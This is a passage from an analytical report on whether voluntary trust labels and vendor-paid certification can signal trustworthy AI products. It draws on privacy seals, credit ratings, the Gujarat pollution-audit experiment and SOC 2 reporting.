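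Evidence from eBay's UK marketplace also supports this. Elfenbein and co-authors found that the site's "top rated seller" badge helped most when sellers had short track records, when markets were more competitive and when few rivals had the badge. This suggests that early adopters can gain more than late ones, which should make the coordination problem between vendors and buyers easier to solve. But eBay's shoppers had to learn only one badge, issued by a website they already used, whereas the first AI vendor with an unfamiliar label has to explain it to every customer.

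### The record of AI labels

The Digital Trust Label is better documented publicly than most. The Swiss Digital Initiative began work on it in 2020 and launched it in January 2022. According to the initiative's *Launch of the Digital Trust Label*, the first holders were the reinsurer Swiss Re and the telecoms company Swisscom. At the time, Credit Suisse was going through its audit, and seven more companies had registered, including Booking.com, Cisco and UBS. Four months later, *Swiss Digital Initiative takes the Digital Trust Label to the international level* (Zahn, 2022) reported that five Swiss companies held the label and another fourteen had committed to getting it that year.

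This was a respectable start, but some of the early interest came from companies that had helped to build the label. Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* lists Swiss Re, Swisscom, Booking.com and Credit Suisse among the seven organisations that tested the criteria. Their applications are weak evidence of whether an outsider would pay. The label also covered digital services in general, such as an insurance app and UNICEF's online donation process in Switzerland. The foundation did not update the criteria specifically for AI until 2024.

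In January 2025 the foundation handed the label to SGS, the Swiss testing and certification company that had been its auditing partner. SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) names five adopters "and others" but gives no total, so the count from May 2022 appears to be the latest public one. SGS was still offering the label in August 2026, according to its *Digital Trust Label Certification*. Certifiers often have no reason to publish a total, so its absence is not evidence of failure. Each certificate lasts three years, so the first holders had to decide whether to renew at about the time of the handover. Figures on those renewals would be better evidence of demand than the original applications are.

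The transfer to SGS, a company listed on the Swiss stock exchange, may have made the label less appealing to the public. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award such a label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. But SGS operates in 119 countries and can offer the label to businesses that already buy its other certificates, which a small foundation in Geneva could not do.

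Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, sells a mark for products that contain AI. Getting the mark typically takes four to eight weeks for a low-risk system and 10 to 12 weeks for a high-risk one, according to Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*. The mark is valid for two years, with a shorter review every year. Nemko does not list a fee or the number of holders alongside these details.

Nemko tells customers that the mark verifies "the highest standards of safety, transparency, and ethical operation". On the same page, it explains that the assessment looks mainly at how a company develops its product and does not test the AI model for bias or accuracy. Larkfield could therefore earn a seal for its ranking tool without anyone checking whether the tool ranks men above equally qualified women. A hospital manager who sees only the seal won't know about this limit. Accuracy was also among the things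 the Swiss interviewees most missed in a label.

CertifAIEd is a certification programme run by IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes standards. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated it "strong" for assurance but only "partial" for giving the market a usable signal, and thought it unclear whether companies had enough incentive to adopt it. They did not count its holders. They also credited the Digital Trust Label with "documented procurement value". That would be the kind of reliance that matters, but the paper gives no example of a buyer asking for the label in a tender.

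### Too many labels

Vendors that want an AI label have many to choose from, and buyers have to work out what the ones they see mean. RAND Europe's 2022 review, which Microsoft commissioned, identified 36 labels, codes of conduct and similar schemes for AI, according to the Swiss Digital Initiative. Some of these were little more than ideas at the time. The Swiss Digital Initiative has put the number of initiatives similar to its own at more than 50.

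Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) show in *Label Confusion* that even when a scheme is honest, a little uncertainty about the standard behind an environmental label can remove much of the label's value to the firms that hold it.

A version of their argument might apply to a hospital that sees an unfamiliar AI label and thinks the standard is equally likely to be strict or lax. In this example, 60% of trustworthy vendors hold the label under either standard. No untrustworthy vendor can get it if the standard is strict, but 60% of them hold it if the standard is lax. For the hospital, an untrustworthy vendor therefore has a 30% chance of holding the label.

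If the hospital thought a well-regarded vendor was 80% likely to be trustworthy before it saw the label, the label raises that probability to 89% by Bayes' rule. For a vendor with a poor reputation, which starts at 20%, the label raises it only to 33%. If the hospital had known that the standard was strict, it would have been certain that both vendors were trustworthy. Its uncertainty about the standard therefore lowers the probability by 11 percentage points for the first vendor and 67 for the second.

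The label also affects how strict the hospital thinks the standard is. The hospital starts out 50% confident that the standard is strict. Its confidence falls to 44% if it sees the label on the well-regarded vendor, and to 17% if it sees the label on the vendor with the poor reputation. Harbaugh and his co-authors call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not want to join any club that would have him as a member. When a vendor badly needs to prove itself, buyers who see its label may mainly conclude that the label is easy to get.

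More labels make the problem worse, because buyers have more standards to learn about and a weak vendor has a better chance of finding a lax one. One of the Swiss interviewees complained that organic food already had about 20 labels and that shoppers could hardly tell them apart. Özpolat and Jank found in their retail data that displaying more than two seals could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase.

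When one label is misused, organisations may also create more labels in response. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of the CE mark, which is supposed to show that a product meets EU requirements. Some manufacturers put it on products that don't, so other organisations introduced additional quality labels, which gave consumers more marks to interpret.

At least eight initiatives are competing to establish a worldwide label for work made without AI, according to Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion*. Their badges, with phrases such as "AI free" and "Proudly Human", appear on books, films, marketing and websites. Some initiatives let anyone download a badge with little or no checking, while others charge for an audit by analysts who also use AI-detection software.

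These labels certify that AI is absent, so they don't compete with the Digital Trust Label or Nemko's mark, but buyers face the same difficulty. The badge a novelist gets by paying for an audit looks much like one somebody else downloaded for free. The initiatives also have to decide what "human-made" means when ordinary writing and editing software contains AI. Each hopes to become the equivalent of the Fairtrade mark, which would be easier if most of the others gave up or agreed on a common definition, but none has much reason to be the first to do either.

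### Investors who believe in responsible AI

Investors may not be a more promising audience than consumers. In a 2026 survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, far more venture-capital investors believed in responsible AI than felt able to assess AI's risks. The survey covered only 56 investors, so the 14% who rated their ability as good were about eight people.

The investors who answered were probably more interested in the subject than most, because Reframe Venture, one of the three organisations behind the survey, recruited through an open call in its newsletter. It had 50 replies at the end of 2025 and hoped for 100 within weeks, but the published survey has 56. The organisers often mention that their wider project involved more than 200 investment funds, which can make the survey look bigger than it was. The trade body UK Private Capital (2026) has since repeated two of the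 survey's percentages, but they come from the same 56 people.

ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that the respondents were struggling to bring responsible AI into their decisions. If this group has trouble assessing AI risks, investors in general probably find it at least as hard. A good certificate could help, since an investor without in-house expertise should value an outside opinion. But the reported results cover investors' beliefs and self-ratings. They don't show whether any investor turned down a company for lacking a certificate or accepted a higher price because it had one. An investor who is unsure about Larkfield could also hire a consultant for a week, which might be cheaper than learning which of several dozen labels to trust.

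In Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey*, nine in ten respondents also saw a financial opportunity in the tools and services that make AI more trustworthy. That is a reason to invest in companies that sell assurance, which is different from relying on a certificate when choosing what else to fund. Investment from these respondents would increase the supply of labels and testing tools, and might leave the hospital with even more labels to compare.

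## Who pays the certifier and how standards slip

A label helps the hospital only if the certifier turns away vendors that don't deserve it, but the certifier's income comes from vendors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. This arrangement, called the applicant-pays model, gives Larkfield some influence over every stage of its own assessment.

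Larkfield chooses its certifier. It can ask several for quotes, and it will probably want to know how long the audit takes and how often applicants fail. It then proposes which products, offices and procedures the auditors will examine, and it can leave out a product it has doubts about. If the auditors find that nobody has tested the ranking tool for age bias, they must decide whether this is a serious failure or a minor gap that Larkfield can fix later. When the certificate expires, Larkfield decides whether to hire the same certifier again.

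Suppose $60,000 of the $150,000 that Larkfield spends on certification each year goes to the certifier, and the audit costs the certifier $40,000. The certifier makes $20,000 each year that Larkfield renews. If it refuses the certificate, it loses that income, and other vendors may hear that it is strict. If the fee is due only when the applicant passes, the certifier also loses the $40,000 it spent on the audit.

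Certifiers can become lenient without being bribed or even consciously deciding to. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

Even a certifier that never favours a client may prefer to tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that learns the quality of what sellers offer and chooses how much to reveal. In a class of markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

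For example, suppose vendors sell tools whose value to a buyer is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and an unsold tool is worth nothing to its vendor. The certifier certifies any tool that does no harm, which here means all of them. If buyers assume that a tool without a certificate is worthless, its vendor earns nothing. A certified tool sells for the average value of $50,000, so the certifier can charge almost $50,000 and every vendor will pay.

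If the certifier instead published each tool's exact value, vendors of poor tools would not pay to be certified. Its most profitable fee would be $25,000, which only vendors of the better half of tools would pay, so its revenue would fall to an average of $12,500 per vendor in the market. The vague certificate therefore earns it about four times as much, although it gives buyers no new information. If some tools did more harm than good, the certifier would refuse to certify them, which is the minimum standard in Lizzeri's result.

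The result depends on the strong assumptions that the certifier has a monopoly, always discovers the true quality and applies its own rule honestly. It also assumes that buyers assume the worst when a certificate is missing. They have little reason to do that while a scheme is new, so the example fits an established mark better than a new AI label.

The sellers in Lizzeri's model also can't change their quality. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal some information, or they would have no incentive to invest. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* analyses a seller who makes this choice and finds that a certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

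Real labels often resemble what Lizzeri predicted. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels for home appliances. The voluntary one, Energy Star, shows only that a product meets a standard. The EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives the exact energy use and expected cost. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, typically keeps its exact test results confidential.

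A vague label can have advantages, though. *Opacity and honest certification* finds that when producers might bribe the certifier, a deliberately imprecise rule sometimes keeps the certifier credible and leads producers to invest more in quality than full disclosure would.

### Shopping for a lenient judge

Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure where a monopolist would reveal too little, presumably because a rival can attract the best sellers by offering them a more exact report. But competition also gives a vendor with a poor tool more chances to find a certifier that will give it a lenient report.

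When vendors can shop among certifiers, a certificate is weaker evidence of trustworthiness, even if every certifier is honest and keeps its standard, because the hospital never hears about the rejections. Suppose each certifier passes 90% of trustworthy vendors and, by mistake, 20% of untrustworthy ones. If vendors can apply only once, a certificate raises the hospital's confidence that a vendor is trustworthy from 80% to about 95%. If vendors can keep applying after a rejection, to up to five certifiers in all, an untrustworthy one has a 67% chance of passing at least once, and a certificate raises the hospital's confidence to only about 86%.

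Credit ratings are a costly example of these problems. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a bond's issuer is to repay, and the issuer usually pays for it. In the years before 2008, agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many investments built from pools of loans, and those investments then collapsed.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a credit rating market in which agencies can understate risk to win business and issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable rating. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value, or when an agency expects to lose less from damage to its reputation. Agencies are also more likely to understate risk in a boom than in a recession. Because issuers shop around, two competing agencies can leave investors worse off than a monopoly would.

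Duflo and colleagues also cite two studies of the agencies' own behaviour. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency's ratings of pooled debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the risks more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades, so the agency seems to have had better information than it used in the ratings it sold. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of a company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

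Credit ratings are an imperfect comparison for AI labels because regulators in many countries used ratings in their own rules, so investors needed them whether or not they trusted them. A hospital can ignore an AI label it doesn't trust. This limits the harm a lenient AI certifier can do, but it also means that a certifier that loses credibility should lose demand much sooner than a rating agency would.

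### When reputation is enough

A certifier that wants to stay in business has a reason to be strict, because nobody needs a certificate that buyers no longer trust. Whether that is enough to keep it strict depends on how likely a bad decision is to be discovered and how much the certifier would then lose.

Suppose a certifier has 50 clients like Larkfield and makes $1 million a year from them. If a scandal would drive away half of them for three years, it would lose $1.5 million. Passing an undeserving vendor brings in $60,000 over the same period, so leniency is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 4%. A certifier with only five such clients would lose $150,000, so leniency would be profitable if the chance were below 40%.

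This is an argument for a few large certifiers, and Duflo and colleagues agree that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives. But they add that recent American history suggests concentration isn't enough without regulatory oversight. One reason may be that large certifiers also have large clients. If one software company brought in $300,000 of that $1 million a year, passing it would be worth $900,000 over three years, and the certifier could profit from leniency unless the chance of exposure was above 60%.

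A lenient certifier's chance of getting caught also depends on what the certificate covers. An electrical product that catches fire leaves evidence, which may help explain why Underwriters Laboratories has lasted since 1894. A tool that ranks candidates unfairly rarely leaves any, so lenient certifiers are least likely to get caught when they certify hidden qualities, which are the ones buyers most need a certificate for.

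### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The state has required audits of plants with high pollution potential since 1996. Under the standard system, each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator.

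The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

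The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers changed the rules for 233 of them, chosen at random, by assigning each plant a random auditor and paying the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

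The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
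| Readings for airborne particles that repeat checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors the plants had hired tended to report figures in this range, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an excellent one. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it.

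The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors joining the experiment. Some false reporting evidently continued, since assigned auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the repeat checks found.

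About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it usually took or threatened such action against plants that exceeded one more than tenfold, so more accurate audits gave only the worst polluters a reason to cut back. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

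Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat checks are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency continues to win business, and an assigned auditor can take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings.

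For AI, the result is more encouraging about auditors than about voluntary labels. The Gujarat plants had to submit an audit or risk closure, although about 30% in each group failed to submit one in a typical year. A vendor in a voluntary scheme can leave and buy another label if it dislikes its assigned auditor. Repeat checks would also be harder, because two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether Larkfield's complaints procedure is adequate, while two laboratories can measure the same waste water with the same method. Random rechecks would probably work best for certificates based on tests that others can repeat, such as comparing how a tool ranks older and younger candidates.

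The experiment also shows the risk of relying on accreditation. Gujarat's regulator had approved all of these auditors as competent, and incompetence did not cause the false reports. They were discovered because someone repeated the measurements.

### Reforms that stop halfway

Governments have usually changed one part of the arrangement at a time. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An agency then gets its fee even if the issuer dislikes the rating, but the issuer still chooses whom to hire next time. Bolton and colleagues recommend combining upfront payment with compulsory disclosure of every rating an agency produces, so that issuers can't hide the bad ones. An AI scheme could similarly publish the names of applicants that failed. Larkfield's lawyers would object, and fewer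 vendors might apply, but the hospital would learn about rejections.

*The Irrelevance of Fee Structures for Certification* gives another reason to doubt reforms that change only the fee. In its model, certifiers respond to a new fee structure by changing what they disclose, and profits and economic efficiency end up the same. The result fails if certifiers can't change their disclosure, as may happen when an outside body's standard fixes what a certificate means.

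American company law did more to change how auditors are supervised than how they are paid. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to supervise the auditors of public companies. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed.

India has adopted part of the Gujarat package. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat eventually changed its audit scheme in response to the study. New national rules in 2025 provide for random selection of auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules also forbid auditors to take on projects where they have financial, family or earlier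 consulting ties. But Mongabay India found that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later government guidelines.

### The case for letting sellers pay

Stahl and Strausz argue that having the hospital pay for certification instead of the seller could make the market less transparent. When sellers pay, buyers can draw a conclusion even from a missing certificate. If a buyer orders the inspection, other buyers can't infer anything about what the seller knows from the lack of one. A certifier that sells to buyers also has a reason to keep the market opaque, because buyers order more inspections when they know less about the products. Stahl and Strausz conclude that it is better for sellers to pay whenever transparency benefits society.

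There is also a practical argument for having Larkfield pay. If 40 hospitals are considering its tool, one audit can serve all of them. If the hospitals have to pay, each may wait for another to order the audit and share the result, or all 40 may pay for much the same work.

These are good arguments against making buyers pay, but a certifier paid by the vendor still has an incentive to please its client. The Gujarat reform suggests a compromise, since its essential feature was that the plant could not choose its auditor or reward a favourable report. Vendors could pay a flat levy into a central fund, and the scheme's owner could assign the auditors. This would keep the advantages that Stahl and Strausz describe while giving each vendor much less power over its auditor.

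Some auditors may also earn more by being strict. Duflo and colleagues mention separate evidence from Gujarat that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices, even under the old system, when many reports were false. This suggests that at least some clients wanted an accurate audit.

### Fast compliance reports

A recent dispute in the software industry concerns a more complicated version of the applicant-pays model. Many business customers ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls over areas such as data security. The Journal of Accountancy has stressed that the report is not formally a certification, but buyers often treat it like one. Software platforms now help companies prepare for these reports quickly, and some also refer the companies to auditors.

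In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver alleged that one of these platforms, the start-up Delve, was fast because it skipped "major framework requirements", as quoted in The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, DeepDelver compared allegedly leaked reports and said they all described the effectiveness of one security procedure in exactly the same words.

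Delve denies this. It replied on 20 March that its templates are starting points, that customers must review and complete their own documents, and that some overlap is normal when companies adopt the same standard controls. In a video on 3 April, its founders said the reports mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and called them "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". But Delve promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global, a Mexican university site. Its chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways. The allegations remain unproven, and identical wording alone does not show that nobody did any testing.

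The accounting profession's concerns go beyond one company. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, specialists warn accountants that their independence is in doubt if they accept unrealistic deadlines, or if the platform that refers clients to them promises a favourable outcome. The journal's *SOC Engagements* lists financial self-interest and pressure to subordinate their judgement among the common threats to independence. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants is watching firms that produce large numbers of SOC 2 reports, and one of its vice-presidents says in *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some rely too heavily on the platforms.

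A platform can put more pressure on an auditor than any single client can. An auditor that displeases Larkfield loses one fee, but an auditor that displeases a platform sending it 200 clients a year may lose most of its business. AI certification could easily develop in the same direction, because start-ups want a badge quickly and software can draft the documents that make up much of the preparation.

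### How leniency reduces demand

At first, a certifier gains by being lenient. In the earlier example of 100 vendors, 54 held a certificate, including six of the 20 untrustworthy ones. If the certifier relaxed its standard and certified six more of the untrustworthy vendors, they would be as likely as trustworthy vendors to hold a certificate. At $20,000 each, these six would add $120,000 a year to the certifier's revenue until buyers noticed.

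When the hospital does notice, it has no reason to keep asking for the certificate. Larkfield can drop it and save $150,000 a year without losing sales. If half of the trustworthy holders do this, a third of the remaining 36 are untrustworthy, and the hospital would do better to buy from a vendor without a certificate.

Buyers may take years to lose trust in a lenient certifier, as they did with the web privacy seal that Edelman studied. When many firms issue the same kind of report, the lenient firm keeps the extra fees, but buyers who can't tell the firms apart trust all of their reports less. The Journal of Accountancy's specialists fear that many poor SOC 2 reports could erode confidence in the service itself. A strict certifier would then lose clients too, and would find it harder to persuade Larkfield that a thorough audit is worth the higher price.

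## Privacy and web seals since 1997

Websites have displayed privacy seals since 1997, so there is a long record of how voluntary trust marks fare under strict and lenient certifiers. The early seals also had an advantage over most AI labels, because large companies wanted the seals to succeed for fear that Congress would otherwise pass a privacy law.

### Three seals and the threat of a law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium, founded TRUSTe in 1997. Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011) names the individual founders as Lori Fena and Charles Jennings, who wanted to encourage websites to disclose their privacy policies. That September the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced WebTrust, a seal that accountants would award after examining a site. The Better Business Bureau, a US network that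 handles complaints about companies, added a privacy seal in March 1999 through its subsidiary BBBOnLine.

In 1998 the White House urged internet companies to regulate themselves or risk government intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). The accountants behind WebTrust hoped it would pre-empt regulation, American Banker's *CPAs Offer To Certify The Security Of Web Sites* reported. Internet News' *BBBOnLine, Corporate Giants Push for Privacy Policies* (1999) lists America Online, Equifax, IBM and Microsoft among more than two dozen sponsors of the BBBOnLine programme. Over 300 companies had applied to the programme by its launch, according to Tech Monitor.

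A company that buys a privacy seal to prevent a law would benefit from the law's absence even if it bought nothing. The largest companies had enough at stake to pay anyway, but a small online shop could rely on them to do so. The seals also had to impress politicians more than shoppers, and politicians can count certified sites more easily than they can judge how strict a certifier is.

The Los Angeles Times' *Web Privacy Programs Are Scrutinized* (2000) compared the three seals in December 2000.

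| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine privacy seal | WebTrust privacy seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Fake names entered on sites to see whether data leaks; outside audits on request | Review before award; random outside audits planned | On-site inspection by an accountant every 90 days |
| Cost | $299 to $6,999 | $200 to $6,000 | Reportedly six figures for some sites |
| Seals awarded | About 2,000 | About 700 | 2 |
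| Applications in process | 600 | 1,400 | Not given |
| Seals revoked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008) describes an early, more informative TRUSTe design, in which three icons would have graded a site's privacy policy as good, acceptable or bad. No site wanted to pay for a bad grade, so TRUSTe replaced the icons with a single badge. Its chief executive later said that companies would not join if TRUSTe required users' active consent for every use of their data. Applicants therefore had considerable influence over both the standard and their own assessments.

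The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, cited the seals in 1999 as a reason to hold off on new privacy laws, but reversed that position in the spring of 2000. At that time, fewer than 3,000 of the hundreds of thousands of websites had a seal from any of the three programmes, and only about a quarter of the top 100 internet retailers had one. AOL and Microsoft sponsored BBBOnLine's seal but had not yet qualified for it.

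People in Washington expected Congress to pass a privacy law in 2001, but it did not. TRUSTe's growth nearly stopped at about the same time. Its member lists, which Edelman recovered from an internet archive, grew from 28 sites in January 1998 to 1,467 in January 2000 and then hardly changed, reaching 1,554 in January 2006. The fading threat of a law may explain this, but so may the dot-com crash, which put many potential applicants out of business. TRUSTe itself counted 2,598 websites in September 2006, perhaps because some members ran several sites.

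### Were certified sites safer?

Edelman tested whether trustworthy sites were more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold the seals. He used traffic data from a large American internet provider to select about half a million of the most visited websites. He then looked up each site's results in automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites for safety.

SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It installed the programs a site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

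| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the TRUSTe seal (0.38% compared with 0.17%). A shopper who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

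To check whether differences in popularity or site type explained the result, Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether an address ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse. They also tended to run complex sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways than simple pages can, so he repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The estimated effect was smaller (a coefficient of −0.19, compared with −0.28 to −0.36 in the full sample) but still statistically significant.

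The BBBOnLine result is much less certain. If its 287 members had been no better than other sites, about seven of them would have failed, and chance alone would produce three or fewer failures about 7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant in any of Edelman's regressions. His data show that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem, but they are only weak evidence that its members were safer than average.

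Edelman says industry sources credited BBBOnLine's record to its detailed evaluation of applicants. A company first had to join its local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements and nearby staff who could check compliance. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-reports.

### TRUSTe's defence

Edelman circulated his findings before formally publishing them in 2009, and TRUSTe (2006) replied on its blog. TRUSTe said its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn certification, and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe accepted that its own programme would err towards calling companies trustworthy, and said SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling them untrustworthy.

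TRUSTe reasonably objected to the measure, because its rules did not forbid sites from sending hundreds of emails a week. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's tests while keeping every promise it had made to TRUSTe. Edelman accepted that the two standards differed, but argued that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. His results are better evidence of what shoppers wanted to know than of whether members broke TRUSTe's rules.

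TRUSTe also responded about the four sites that Edelman had named on his blog. Two had left the programme: Direct-Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent, and MaxMoolah, which had brought a test address 485 emails a week. TRUSTe had never certified the third, FunWebProducts, and had listed it as a customer by mistake. The fourth, Webhancer, was still certified but would have to submit its tracking software to a new programme. In a comment below the post, a TRUSTe employee acknowledged that some companies had left the programme because Edelman pointed them out.

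By Connolly's count, TRUSTe eventually blamed database errors for more than a dozen disputed listings, many of which had stayed up for over a year. Errors on that scale would not account for Edelman's result, because even if 12 of his 50 bad sites had never held a seal, 4.2% of the remaining seal holders would still be bad sites.

TRUSTe's handling of complaints provides evidence independent of SiteAdvisor. In a fact sheet covering the 2005 financial year, TRUSTe (2007) reported 2,613 complaints, no escalated investigations and one company terminated. In the same year it acted on 3,018 violations of its own trademark. The terminated company appears to have been Gratis Internet, which offered free iPods. New York's attorney general accused Gratis of selling the details of 7.2 million people. TRUSTe had looked into the company in 2004 and found no violation.

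In several larger cases, TRUSTe decided that the problem fell outside its certification. When AOL passed members' details to telemarketers, TRUSTe and AOL said the seal covered aol.com but not members.aol.com, where the site sent people who joined. When RealNetworks' music software secretly collected listening habits, TRUSTe declined to investigate because the data did not pass through the website. TRUSTe said it aimed to fix problems, and that expelling members would not do that. This policy is reasonable for a mediator, but shoppers thought the seal meant that a site had passed a test.

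### How the weak seal outlasted the strict one

In December 2000 BBBOnLine had twice as many applications in process as seals awarded. Some years later it reported only 631 certificates on its website, so most of those applicants evidently never became lasting members. Edelman describes a backlog and a slow approval process. Enough companies were interested for the programme to grow, at least at first, but it could not or would not approve them fast enough.

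BBBOnLine stopped taking applications in 2007 and closed its privacy programme on 1 July 2008. Two weeks later TRUSTe, which had about 2,400 members, gave up its non-profit status and accepted investment from Accel, a venture-capital firm. Accel also owned part of Facebook, a TRUSTe member.

The Better Business Bureau sold far more of its other web seal, the Reliability seal, which involved less scrutiny of each company. That seal had 9,480 holders by March 2001, according to *BBBOnLine Inc*, and about 50,000 by the time Edelman published. This was roughly 80 times as many as the privacy seal had, although both seals had the same organisation's reputation behind them. Edelman found that companies with the Reliability seal were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

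BBBOnLine's strictness did not guarantee its honesty. Connolly cites a 2000 analysis of a complaint against eBay, in which BBBOnLine appeared to withdraw a published decision after eBay threatened to leave. With only 700 members, BBBOnLine had good reason to avoid losing a famous one.

TRUSTe's survival fits Edelman's account of buyers who learn slowly or not at all. Respectable companies joined early, and eBay showed the seal on the page where new users registered, so shoppers got used to seeing it on sites they already trusted. Less reputable companies could later gain some of that trust by paying for membership.

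If this is right, the average quality of members should have fallen over time, and Edelman found that it did.

| TRUSTe member list | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
| July 2004 | 1,331 | 2.7% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The last figure is lower than 5.4% because this series covers every site on TRUSTe's list, while the earlier comparison covered only members among the half-million popular sites. In January 2006, 3.4% of the full list was 53 sites, so nearly all the bad members seem to have been among those popular sites.

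The zero for 1998 is weak evidence, because 28 average sites would be expected to include fewer than one bad site. Edelman also had no safety tests from those years, so he applied recent ratings to old lists. Some dishonest early members may have gone out of business before anyone could test them, which would make the early lists look better than they were. The rise after 2000 is more convincing because the lists were larger and more recent.

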